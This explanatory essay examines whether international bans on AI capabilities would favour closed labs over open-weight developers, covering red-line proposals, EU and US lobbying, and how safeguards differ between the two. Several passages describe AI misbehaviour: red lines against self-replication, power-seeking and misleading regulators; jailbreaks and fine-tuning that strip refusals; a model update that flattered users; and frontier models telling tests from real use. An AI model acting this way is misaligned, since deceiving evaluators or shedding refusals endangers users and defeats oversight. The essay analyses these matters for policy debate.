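# The objection that prohibitions on AI capabilities favor closed labs over open-weight developers

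## What are capability red lines, and what is an open-weight model?

An international red line for artificial intelligence is a proposed agreement between states to ban certain uses or abilities of AI systems, however useful they might be. Scientists, campaigners and some governments have pressed for such bans, mostly because they fear that advanced systems could help people make weapons of mass destruction, attack computer networks on a large scale or escape human control. Some proposals would restrict what people do with AI, while others would restrict what a system is able to do. Developers and defenders of open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, object to the second kind. They argue that a ban on dangerous capabilities would fall mainly on open release and leave the strongest AI with a few companies that keep their models private.

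### The Beijing statement and the Global Call

An early version of the idea came out of a meeting in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western experts, brought the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao together with governance scholars such as Xue Lan of Tsinghua University. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) they named five things that no AI system should do:

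- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance;
- act to increase its own power and influence unduly;
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how close it is to any of the above.

The scientists worded the red lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception as limits on what a system should be *able* to do. A system with one of these abilities would cross the line even if nobody ever used the ability.

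They also wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability, and to hold "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models". Limits on distribution matter to open-weight developers because publishing a model's weights is distribution. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), an announcement by FAR.AI, the research organisation behind the meeting's host, instead describes the statement as a call to prohibit the *development* of such systems. So even the earliest proposal leaves some doubt about whether the red line applies to developing a model or to distributing it.

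The better-known appeal, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, followed on 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly. Two civil-society groups, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, run the campaign. More than 200 prominent people and 50 organisations signed at the launch, and the totals have since passed 300 and 90. The signatories come from both closed and open-weight developers. They include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton; the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence; and Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its GLM models.

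The Call is a few paragraphs long, and its one demand is that governments reach an international agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. Its organisers give examples of red lines in an accompanying Q&A, but they endorse none in particular and leave the definitions to negotiation between scientists and diplomats.

### What has come of the deadline

As of early December 2026, governments have not reached such an agreement, and there is no sign that they will by the end of the year.

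The organisers had proposed that states endorse some first red lines at India's AI summit in February, that the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance define verifiable ones in Geneva in July, and that a General Assembly resolution or ministerial statement open the way to treaty talks by December. Even this would have fallen short of the agreement the Call demanded. When UN Secretary-General António Guterres opened the Geneva meeting, he said the world still needed common baselines for frontier systems, meaning the most capable models of the day, according to the UN text of his remarks. He was still asking for them when he addressed the Security Council on 24 November, as Xinhua reported in *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). A day earlier, at a summit in Barbados, he had urged states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year,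 that is, by late 2027.

The closest thing to a result is a joint statement of September 2026, in which leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission called for tighter control of frontier models. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the terms, under which companies should test models before launch and let qualified outsiders assess them, and UN members should consider a new body that would convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. The United States and China did not sign, and the terms do not forbid any capability.

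The Call's organisers welcomed the statement, but a year after the campaign began and three months before its deadline, they still had to urge governments to open negotiations on international thresholds "now". They did so in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which CeSIA and The Future Society co-wrote. They also asked governments to limit one capability, recursive self-improvement (AI that improves itself), until developers can pursue it safely.

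Washington and Beijing have made a little progress on restricting uses of AI, rather than capabilities. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that rely on AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026), but the agreement applies to armies, not model developers.

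### Uses and capabilities

The Call's organisers draw the same distinction. Some of their examples are use prohibitions, which forbid giving an AI system nuclear launch authority, using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, and passing off a chatbot as a human being. A model may be able to do all of this, but the rule binds the person or government that would use it that way, and it applies equally whether the model came from a paid service or a free download.

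Their other examples concern what they call AI "behaviors", which they gloss as what the systems can do. These are capability prohibitions. The verbs differ from one to the next:

| Example | What the organisers suggest prohibiting |
|---|---|
| Self-replication | *Development and deployment* of systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation |
| Termination | *Development* of systems that people could not shut down at once after losing meaningful control of them |
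| Weapons of mass destruction | *Deployment* of systems that facilitate the development of such weapons |
| Cyberattack | *Uncontrolled release* of agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure |

The same concern can lead to either a use prohibition or a capability prohibition. The Call's organisers list generating child sexual abuse material among prohibited *uses*. In December 2025, The Future Society gathered 76 experts from 16 countries in London to discuss possible red lines. Its report, *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, records a demand that publicly deployed advanced systems must not be *able* to generate such material. It also records a proposal to bar from public release any system that can shift beliefs at a scale that threatens the autonomy of a large proportion of its users, and notes that the participants did not fully agree on the specific lines. The wording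 matters a great deal to open-weight developers because a capability prohibition would make it an offence to release a model that can generate abuse material, while a use prohibition would apply to the person who generates it.

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post by proponents on the OECD's AI policy site, describes a behavioural red line as something the system must never do, even under instruction. For instance, it must refuse every request for help with biological weapons, even when users try "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get round its safety filters. On this reading, a model could contain dangerous knowledge and still comply with the red line, as long as it kept refusing. This helps a developer who controls the model, but it helps one who has published it much less, because people who can retrain the model can train the refusals out.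 After that, there is little difference between what the model will do and what it can do.

The post acknowledges that red lines are hard to define. Self-replication involves identifiable actions, so a technical test for it might be possible, whereas "power-seeking" could describe ordinary pursuit of a goal that a user has set. Proponents want developers to prove in advance that their systems will stay within the lines. Their answer on whether the makers of today's language models could do so is "probably they cannot." If applied strictly, that standard would stop closed models as well as open ones. It is unclear how strictly negotiators would interpret it, and much of the later argument depends on this.

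### Three points at which a line can apply

A capability red line can apply when a developer builds a model, offers it as a service, or publishes its weights.

A red line on development applies before any decision about release, so it stops open and closed developers at the same point. Some treaty proposals set such a line by limiting training, and companies have adopted voluntary versions. The Call's organisers cite OpenAI's commitment to "halt further development" of a model with a critical level of cyber-offensive ability until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

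A red line on service instead lets a developer possess the model but forbids it from giving customers access to the dangerous ability. A company that keeps its weights private can comply in several ways, such as using stronger filters or serving only a short list of vetted customers, and it can still use the model internally. The September 2026 statement on self-improvement seems to address this gap, since it calls for an enforcement authority whose safety requirements also cover internal deployment.

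A line on publishing touches only developers who would post the files. "Uncontrolled release", in the cyberattack example, comes closest to this.

"Deployment" can cover both running a service and publishing weights, so a ban on deploying dangerous systems appears to treat closed and open-weight developers equally. Whether it does in practice depends on what each kind of developer can do to make a deployment safe.

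### Open-weight, open-source and closed models

A trained model consists largely of weights, numbers adjusted during training until the model produces useful output. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model and change it through further training, known as fine-tuning. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) calls a model open-weight when the public can download its weights and freely modify them. A closed model stays on computers that its developer or a partner controls, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface.

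"Open-source" strictly means that the developer releases the weights, the code, and enough information about the training data for others to study the model and rebuild it. Many releases that companies advertise as open leave out the data or part of the code, so "open-source AI" in a headline usually means open-weight. The distinction matters little for red lines, because the weights are what someone needs to run a model and repurpose it.

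Open-weight models vary enormously in size. Özcan and colleagues found in mid-2025 that, among the ten most-downloaded text-generating models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, some were about 400 times larger than others. Size is only a rough guide to ability, but a red line on catastrophic capabilities would not affect most small models, so the dispute concerns the largest and most capable ones.

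What separates open from closed, for present purposes, is what a developer can still do after launch. The maker of a closed model can:

- monitor requests and look for patterns of abuse;
- filter what goes in and what comes out, with software that sits outside the model;
- ban users;
- patch the model for everyone at once;
- withdraw it.

An open-weight developer has these powers over any service it runs itself, but not over copies on other people's machines. It can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone switch to it, and deleting the original file doesn't remove the copies. Özcan and colleagues write that such models have "no undo button". Licence terms offer limited protection. Meta's forbade military use of its models, but Chinese military users allegedly used them anyway. Copies keep the refusals that the developer trained into the model, but others can remove these by fine-tuning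 at little cost, and well-meaning users sometimes weaken them by accident.

Jailbreaks also work on closed models, whose safeguards depend on the diligence of the company that runs them. But when something goes wrong, the company can act on every copy in use.

### The objection

The objection starts from that difference in control. Suppose a rule bars anyone from making a model available above a certain level of dangerous capability without adequate safeguards. A closed developer whose model passes that level can add monitoring, filters and customer checks and keep selling access, or it can keep the model for its own use. An open-weight developer cannot guarantee the same safeguards once people have downloaded the weights, and it may be liable for what they do with them, so its legally safest choice is to withhold the weights. As models improve and more of them pass the level, the best downloadable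 model falls further behind the best closed one. Objectors conclude that a capability prohibition, even one with the same wording for everyone, would end open release at the frontier and leave the most powerful AI to the few firms that can afford to build it and choose to keep it closed.

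## Who makes the objection, and against which rules?

Written out in full, the objection has five steps:

1. A rule sets its limit by what a model can do, not by what anyone does with it.
2. Developers who publish weights cannot control what people do with them afterwards.
3. Open release therefore becomes legally risky at a lower level of capability than closed access does.
4. Developers keep their strongest models private, and the frontier stays with a few closed firms.
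5. That concentration is worse than the danger the rule avoids.

These claims need different kinds of support. Hardly anyone disputes that developers lose control of published weights. The legal risk that follows depends on how lawmakers word a rule and which safeguards they accept. The claim about a few closed firms is a forecast, and it assumes that open developers would otherwise reach the frontier. Weighing concentration against danger means comparing two harms that nobody can measure well. So a supporter of red lines can agree that capability rules burden open developers more and still want those rules.

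Objectors have rarely made the whole argument at once. It grew out of two complaints that were separate in 2023, one about regulating a technology instead of its uses, the other about big companies writing rules for their rivals. Both concerned domestic or EU law, not treaties.

### Mistral, France and the AI Act

In autumn 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, the European Parliament wanted the law to put duties on the makers of foundation models, the large general models underneath products such as ChatGPT. Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral AI, a French start-up that publishes the weights of many of its models, objected in a statement that Willison (2023) reproduced on 16 November. He wrote that lawmakers could not regulate an engine apart from its use. He argued that governments don't regulate the C programming language even though people can write malware in it, and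 instead ban the malware and strengthen their networks. He considered a language model just a more abstract way of programming a computer, and saw nothing in how such models behaved that justified changing the law.

Mensch's comparison of models to programming languages works as long as a model does nothing without a skilled user. But a capable model can explain to a novice how to write malware, which a programming language can't do. His argument also relies on how models behaved in 2023, so it has to be made again for each stronger generation.

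Mensch had already applied the principle to his own product. Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, with no moderation built in, and the model gave detailed instructions for making a bomb, which ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama refused to do. Mensch told Sifted that this "was not a mistake". He thought that the company building an application should be responsible for distributing it safely, and that model developers should supply the tools for doing so. That division of labour makes sense when a business builds a product on the model, but it leaves nobody responsible for safety when someone who wants to make a bomb downloads the weights directly.

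The French government took a similar position. On 17 November, President Emmanuel Macron told a start-up event that the law should regulate uses "rather than the technologies themselves", according to Firstpost's *France Prez Emmanuel Macron warns against over regulating artificial intelligence* (2023). France, Germany and Italy then wrote a joint paper based on the same principle. The three governments said the risk lay in applications of AI and wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models, Rinke reported in *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation*. The codes would bind companies of any size that signed up, with no sanctions at first, according to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*.

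Cédric O, the Mistral cofounder who led its lobbying, had been Macron's digital economy minister until the year before. According to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, O played a key role in turning the French government against the rules. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, publicly objected that former ministers should not lobby on their old portfolio, as Meyer (2023) recounts in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*. The German MEP Axel Voss rejected the joint paper, saying that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency and cybersecurity, which Parliament was already asking for.

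Mensch and the three governments opposed duties on *any* foundation model, so this was not yet an argument about open against closed models. Meyer noted that their plan would have covered the ChatGPT app but not GPT-4, the closed model beneath it, so OpenAI stood to gain too. The text that negotiators agreed on in December kept some duties for model makers. On 11 December, Macron called the plans "not a good idea" and said they could make Europe lose its competitiveness, according to Brussels Signal's *EU's AI regulation framework 'not a good idea', Macron says* (2023).

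One reply, a 2023 commentary in the legal forum Verfassungsblog, estimated that compliance would cost roughly 1% of total development costs for models less powerful than GPT-4, and argued that smaller firms such as Mistral could and should pay this. That is a fair answer to a complaint about paperwork, but it does not address a developer's exposure to what strangers do with its weights, which the later objection mostly depends on.

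Mensch has since become less critical of the law and more critical of his competitors. By March 2025 he thought EU regulation had been premature but was "in a workable state" and not Europe's biggest problem (Bertuzzi, 2025). In May 2026 he testified under oath to a French parliamentary inquiry that he and his cofounders had worked for the big American companies and started Mistral to counter the oligopoly they saw forming. He described publishing a model as a way to decentralise the market and displace established players (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026). A month later he accused American rivals of using fear to "solidify monopolies", according to *Mistral AI CEO slams US rivals' 'fear marketing' on AI regulation*, PulseAugur's summary of a franceinfo report.

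### The charge of regulatory capture

That is an accusation of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends rules to its own advantage. In the autumn of 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused OpenAI, Google and Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying" for rules that would favour their own models and concentrate power over the technology. He also thought that fellow scientists who warned of doomsday were giving ammunition to people who wanted to ban open-source research.

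*Meta and IBM face off against Google and Microsoft* (O'Brien, 2023) appeared on 5 December, the day Meta and IBM launched the AI Alliance, a group promoting open AI development. In it, IBM's head of government affairs, Chris Padilla, called the warnings about open source "a classic regulatory capture approach". He said Microsoft had behaved the same way when open-source programs threatened Windows and Office. LeCun also made a positive argument, writing that if AI systems are going to hold all human knowledge and culture, everyone must be able to contribute to them. This is an early version of the claim that concentration is the greater harm.

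On the closed side, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had already admitted to the motive that LeCun suspected. He said in April 2023 that there were "near-term and commercial incentives against open source". He also said that a future system might be too powerful to make public, such as one that had learned to start its own biological laboratory, and the commercial motive doesn't make that worry less reasonable.

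With California's SB 1047, the dispute became about a specific bill. It would have put safety duties on developers of models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and $100 million to train. The state senate passed it in 2024, and the governor later vetoed it. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, opposed it in *SB 1047, AI regulation, and unlikely allies for open models*, published in his newsletter, Interconnects. He treated the complaint that small developers could not afford to comply as a common refrain against technology regulation. He gave more weight to the concern that a company publishing a model above the threshold could be held liable for harm done with derivative models, the versions others make by altering it, and would therefore think harder about publishing at all.

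Lambert also noted that the open community shares bare models, while a service like ChatGPT combines a model with other models and software. He argued that if a law regulates "the model", a company with a complicated system can interpret that term to suit itself, but people who share weights can't.

The politics of SB 1047 fit poorly with the claim that closed labs seek regulation to hold back open-weight developers. Lambert reported that Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a leading closed lab, had called the kind of regulation in the bill premature. Lambert also listed two academics, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, among the bill's supporters.

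### The argument assembled

The fullest statement of the objection is *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary that AI Frontiers published that August. OpenAI had just published the weights of GPT-OSS, two days before releasing the stronger GPT-5 as a closed model. Meta, long the champion of open models, had delayed its largest one and was hinting that it might keep future ones private. The commentator saw an unspoken consensus forming that open models should stay behind the frontier, and blamed a precautionary attitude to risks that nobody yet understands.

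Unlike many defenders of open models, the commentator concedes the other side's main point that, all else equal, an open model is easier to misuse than its closed equivalent. The essay objects to bills in Congress that would license open release only for low-risk frontier models and make some uploads and downloads a crime, and to state proposals from California to Vermont that would make developers liable for misuse by third parties. Such proposals often exempt cheap or small models. The commentator calls this a "regulatory cliff" because an open developer that outgrows the exemption faces uncertain liability and has no clear way to comply. A closed developer can satisfy licensing rules, export controls and vague standards of "reasonable care" much more easily. Closed firms also have the most influence over the customs that courts would use to judge what is reasonable.

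The commentator argues that the alternative to open models at the frontier is "digital feudalism", where workers, small firms and public agencies rent essential tools from a few companies and can neither inspect nor adapt them. The commentator would permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only when it poses an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. Banks could block payments, for instance, or suppliers could control the ingredients of weapons.

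The commentator makes two concessions that weaken the conclusion. The first is that frontier models cost so much that perhaps only a few rich firms could build them under any law, and those firms may not want to share them. The second is that the state could require outside evaluation before release and a documented decision to publish. These requirements go some way towards a capability rule, so the disagreement is over what should happen after a bad evaluation result. The claim that the best models gave bad actors "only negligible advantages" dates from August 2025, and the argument needs new evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

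Lambert returned to the subject in June 2026 with the investor and writer Kevin Xu. In *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, Lambert and Xu (2026) feared that new federal measures might ban open models, on purpose or by accident. The government had just moved to review advanced models and had barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's strongest ones. Lambert and Xu describe Anthropic and OpenAI as a "duopoly" and open-weight models as the only counterweight for start-ups, universities and businesses. They cite the precedent of Linux, the open operating system that ended the dominance of Windows on servers and now runs most cloud computing.

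They are much less careful about danger than the AI Frontiers commentator. They flatly deny that AI changes the old case for open source, and they say that more eyes make software safer. Linux users want to install an update that fixes a bug, but someone who downloads a model to misuse it will not install a safer version.

### The dispute of July 2026

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that scored near the top of industry benchmarks and cost much less than its American rivals. Four days later Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported signs that the US government might ban such models. Parts of the administration had already tried in 2025, when officials considered putting Chinese labs on the Entity List, a trade blacklist that cuts firms off from American business unless a licence is granted. They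 also considered letting US companies host Chinese models only if the companies guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Colleagues who worried about stifling innovation blocked both plans, but some of those colleagues had since left.

David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, responded with the bluntest version of the capture charge, writing that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". A source close to the administration told Axios that the labs or their allies came forward every three to five months with an idea for banning open-source models. This is the most specific evidence for the charge, but it comes from one anonymous person, and "or their allies" could include many people outside the labs. OpenAI's spokesperson answered that progress in Chinese open-weight models was "not an argument against openness" but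 showed the need for a national framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

Officials were meanwhile making a different case, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). They accused Moonshot of distillation, meaning that it had trained its model on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. The president's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that distillation in general played a vital role in open innovation but that covert, industrial-scale copying was unacceptable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. The article also reports that British and American government testers had just found Kimi K3's cyber abilities significantly below those of other frontier models, which complicates the security argument. The threatened measures would therefore have singled out models by country of origin and alleged theft,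 not by capability. That makes them an imperfect example of the rule that objectors fear, although objectors feared the same result from them, an American market left to a few closed labs.

On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories argue that open weights let organisations build on advanced models without paying frontier prices for every task, keep their data to themselves and avoid dependence on one supplier. They acknowledge that losing control of the weights brings "real and distinct risks", but argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They add that closed models can be breached or fail in ways outsiders never see, and that concentrating capability in a few of them creates single points of failure. They ask policymakers to avoid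 "premature restrictions" and to tie protections to demonstrated harms.

The letter had 25 signatories at first, including Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Mistral and Hugging Face. Google and OpenAI, which mostly sell closed models, joined over the following weekend, but Anthropic did not sign. Willison counted 235 companies on 2 August in *Open letters about AI development* (2026), and the list at Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) had more than 270 by 3 August.

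Amodei replied on 27 July in a post for Anthropic. He wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States and use it for conquest or repression, which it could do whether or not anyone publishes the weights. He also fears that people will misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and he thinks open-weight models may carry more of this risk because their developers give up control of them. But in his view, forbidding American businesses to use open-weight models would not stop an attacker, and it would protect companies like his from competition, which he said was never his goal.

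He instead proposed keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, cracking down on industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release. Weaker models from start-ups and universities would be exempt. He rejected the signatories' view that openness tends to favour defenders. He suggested that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and delivering a defence takes years. He thought testing, rather than assumption, should settle such questions.

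In his post, Amodei does not say what happens to a model that fails a test, and this matters to open developers. If the only consequence is a published report, testing adds little burden beyond its cost. If failure bars release until the developer adds safeguards, the rule is a capability prohibition, and the five steps apply to it. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic has elsewhere proposed a regulator modelled on the US aviation authority to screen advanced models before release, which suggests the stricter version.

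Two days later, Mike Masnick replied to Amodei on the technology blog Techdirt in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026). He charged that Amodei opposed a ban while asking for bans on everything that makes open-weight models good. He argued that safety does not justify a crackdown on distillation, because a test catches a dangerous capability however the model acquired it, and that the crackdown could only serve to hobble cheaper competitors. He thought safety testing was important but warned that a legal mandate tends to become expensive box-ticking that only the largest firms can manage.

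Masnick's argument about motive doesn't address Amodei's stated reason for the distillation measure, which was to keep Beijing from catching up, not to prevent misuse. Anyone who thinks that goal is mistaken has to argue against it directly. Masnick's argument about effect is stronger, and Amodei's account supports part of it. Amodei says distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier. Many of those developers publish their weights, so preventing distillation would leave the best downloadable models further behind, whatever the measure's purpose. The exemption for less capable models weakens the complaint about box-ticking, though a start-up that succeeds will outgrow the exemption.

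The *New York Times* found that the White House chief of staff and two cabinet secretaries had debated sanctions, a blacklist and a bar on US cloud companies dealing with Chinese makers of open models, but backed off after an outcry from Silicon Valley. OpenAI and Anthropic had pressed for restrictions on Chinese rivals on national security grounds, according to the summary of the *Times* account in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. This fits with Amodei's denial if those restrictions were the ones he openly supports.

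In early August the administration settled on a voluntary review of closed models before release. The framework states that nothing in it restricts open models once they are out, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed more afraid of a closed oligopoly than of Chinese competition. But the exemption looked provisional, because officials told AI companies that same week that they were considering extending the review to open-weight models (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*). The government did not publish the framework, and smaller labs complained that they could not read the rules. One critic called the result a "licensing regime" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*).

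By mid-October the government had still not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). But two of Amodei's three measures advanced by other routes. Anthropic made its models harder to distil in October, and in November the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips through data centres in third countries (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*). Chinese developers now face a "dire future", according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*. If their releases slow down, the effect Masnick predicted will have occurred without any rule on open weights.

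### Who gains from what

Almost everyone who took a public position that July had money at stake.

| Party | Source of income | What open models do for it |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chips | More models in use mean more chips sold, including to users who don't buy from the closed labs |
| Cloud companies | Renting out computing power | Makers and users of open models are customers, whom a ban could take away |
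| Firms building on others' models, such as Replit | Software services | Cheaper models, more room to adapt them, and pressure on closed labs' prices |
| Mistral | Hosting, a software platform and custom applications | Publishing weights helps it displace larger rivals |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Mostly paid access to private models | Cheap substitutes threaten their margins as they prepare to sell shares to the public |

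Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observed that how a company makes money can help predict its position. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, went further and wrote that she didn't believe the moral language on any side. She noted that Nvidia has a particular reason to promote open models, because OpenAI and Anthropic want to design their own chips and may buy fewer of Nvidia's.

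The prediction does not always hold, since Google and OpenAI sell closed models but signed the letter. Forlini suggests that OpenAI, whose own releases officials had delayed, may have feared letting the government decide which models companies can offer. Restrictions might not profit the closed labs, because higher AI prices could slow adoption and reduce their margins too, as Axios points out.

A speaker's interest should lower readers' trust in claims that only the speaker can check, such as a lab's account of what its unreleased model can do or a lobbyist's account of what a rival said in private. It matters less when outsiders can check the claim. They can examine whether weights can be recalled, whether testing costs 1% of a budget or 30%, and whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen, and the answers don't depend on who raised the questions. There are also interests on both sides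 of this debate, so anyone who rejects Amodei's argument because Anthropic sells closed models also has to reject Huang's because Nvidia sells chips.

The most useful statements are those that go against the speaker's interests. The letter's signatories admit that no one can control weights once they are released, and Amodei admits that a ban would shield his company from competition. People with no model to sell also disagree. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, for instance, opposed a ban and proposed that every model, open or closed, should have to pass safety tests to be sold in the United States, which is close to Amodei's position.

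### What objectors have said about international red lines

The objectors have said very little about international red lines. Mensch, LeCun and IBM in 2023, Lambert in 2024 and the letter's signatories in 2026 were all addressing lawmakers in Brussels, Sacramento or Washington. The AI Frontiers commentator mentions researchers who want "nonproliferation" of frontier models, but the essay is about American bills and liability. At India's AI summit in February 2026, Mensch dismissed talk of extreme risks from Amodei and from OpenAI's Sam Altman, who had suggested an international agency for AI, as largely a diversion. He was disputing the warnings, not the terms of any agreement. What Mistral, Meta and the French government said about the AI Act or a US ban does not establish their positions on red lines.

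In the July dispute, the clearest statements about international rules came from closed labs. Amodei wrote that mandatory testing would have to be global to work, so even the Chinese Communist Party would need to agree. He thought a limited deal on biological weapons was possible because China also has reason to fear them. He also signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Willison counted 1,324 signatures on it from employees of frontier AI companies. Among open-weight developers, Z.ai has gone further than any objector toward supporting international rules by signing the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*.

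Applying the objection to a treaty means extending an argument that people made about other rules, and some of it does not carry over. Lambert and Xu warn that if the United States restricts open models, the rest of the world will adopt China's. That is a strong point against a national rule, but it has no force against an agreement that China has joined and obeys. The worry about concentration becomes stronger under a treaty, because a developer that dislikes one country's law can publish from another, but could not move to avoid a rule that every country enforced.

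## Why does the same capability rule weigh more on open release?

Nobody in the July dispute denied that developers lose control of the weights they publish. Whether a capability rule burdens these developers more depends on what control they lose and how much of that loss a regulator takes into account. They lose control in four ways, each of which makes a capability limit harder to meet.

### Safeguards that stay on the server

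The filters and account monitoring that protect a closed service run outside the model. A developer can publish filtering software along with its weights, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone running the model can trivially switch it off.

Rules that take safeguards into account therefore favour developers who can keep those safeguards running. Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, have a general risk framework with a "yellow zone" for models whose dangers are tolerable only with extra protection. The protections are identity checks on users, limits on the service's inputs and outputs, and oversight of where people deploy the model. In November 2026 Concordia AI and the open-weight developer Z.ai adapted the framework to open release. Their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk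 Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that all three protections depend on the developer controlling the point where users access the model. A closed lab can apply them and launch a yellow-zone model, but an open developer with the same model has to delay the release, restrict who gets the weights or offer only a hosted service.

### Refusals that others can remove

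A model's trained refusals are released with its weights, but other people can train them out. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel report that Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of advanced open models with the safeguards deliberately removed, including hundreds made from OpenAI's GPT-OSS. Researchers are working on refusals that are harder to train out, though the *International AI Safety Report 2025* called the available techniques immature.

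Most users don't need the skill to remove a model's safeguards themselves, because a capable team can do it and publish the result for everyone else. Tse and colleagues add that the largest models need so much computing power to run and retrain that the danger at the frontier comes mainly from well-resourced groups.

People who download an open model can remove its refusals, so a regulator who tested it only with refusals intact would learn little about what they could do with it. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend judging an open model by the most that a well-resourced outsider could get out of it, and treating it as having crossed a threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed model. OpenAI ran a test of this kind before releasing GPT-OSS. It trained the model to perform malicious tasks under controlled conditions, and released it after concluding that it was no more dangerous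 than models already available. Casper and colleagues, whose survey mostly covers models from 2025, knew of no other frontier open-weight developer that had reported such a test before release.

### The same model under a 10% rule

Suppose a rule forbids anyone from offering the public a model that helps with more than 10% of the forbidden requests in a standard test. Suppose also that a company has trained a model that helps with 1% of them when its safeguards are on and 60% when they are off.

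| How the company offers the model | What the public can obtain | Forbidden requests it helps with (invented) | Result under a 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed service | The model with safeguards on | 1% | Passes |
| Open weights | The model with safeguards off | 60% | Fails |

The model is the same in both rows. The company could even build a successor that helps with 90% of forbidden requests when unprotected and still sell access to it, if safeguards kept the service below 10%. An open developer has to keep the *unprotected* model below 10%, so the same number sets two very different limits on how capable a model can be. That difference may grow over time. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap between a model's dangerous abilities with and without safeguards widens as models get larger.

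### No recall

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI could not have withdrawn those copies if someone had found a similar fault.

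A closed lab's underestimate of a danger lasts until the lab notices and responds, but an open developer's lasts as long as people keep copies of the model. Such mistakes are likely because the best ways of drawing out a model's abilities may become evident only after release, as Ramakrishnan observes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 law review article. Frontier models also increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes the tests less reliable. In the invented example, a closed lab might be comfortable with a score of 9%, but an open developer who suspected that the true figure was 12% would have good reason to hold the model back. The fear of an irreversible error therefore makes the practical limit for open developers lower than the written one.

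Releasing a model in stages recovers some of this lost safety. Z.ai first let vetted security partners examine GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access through its own service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This gave it time to find problems while it could still act on them.

### Old weights, new methods

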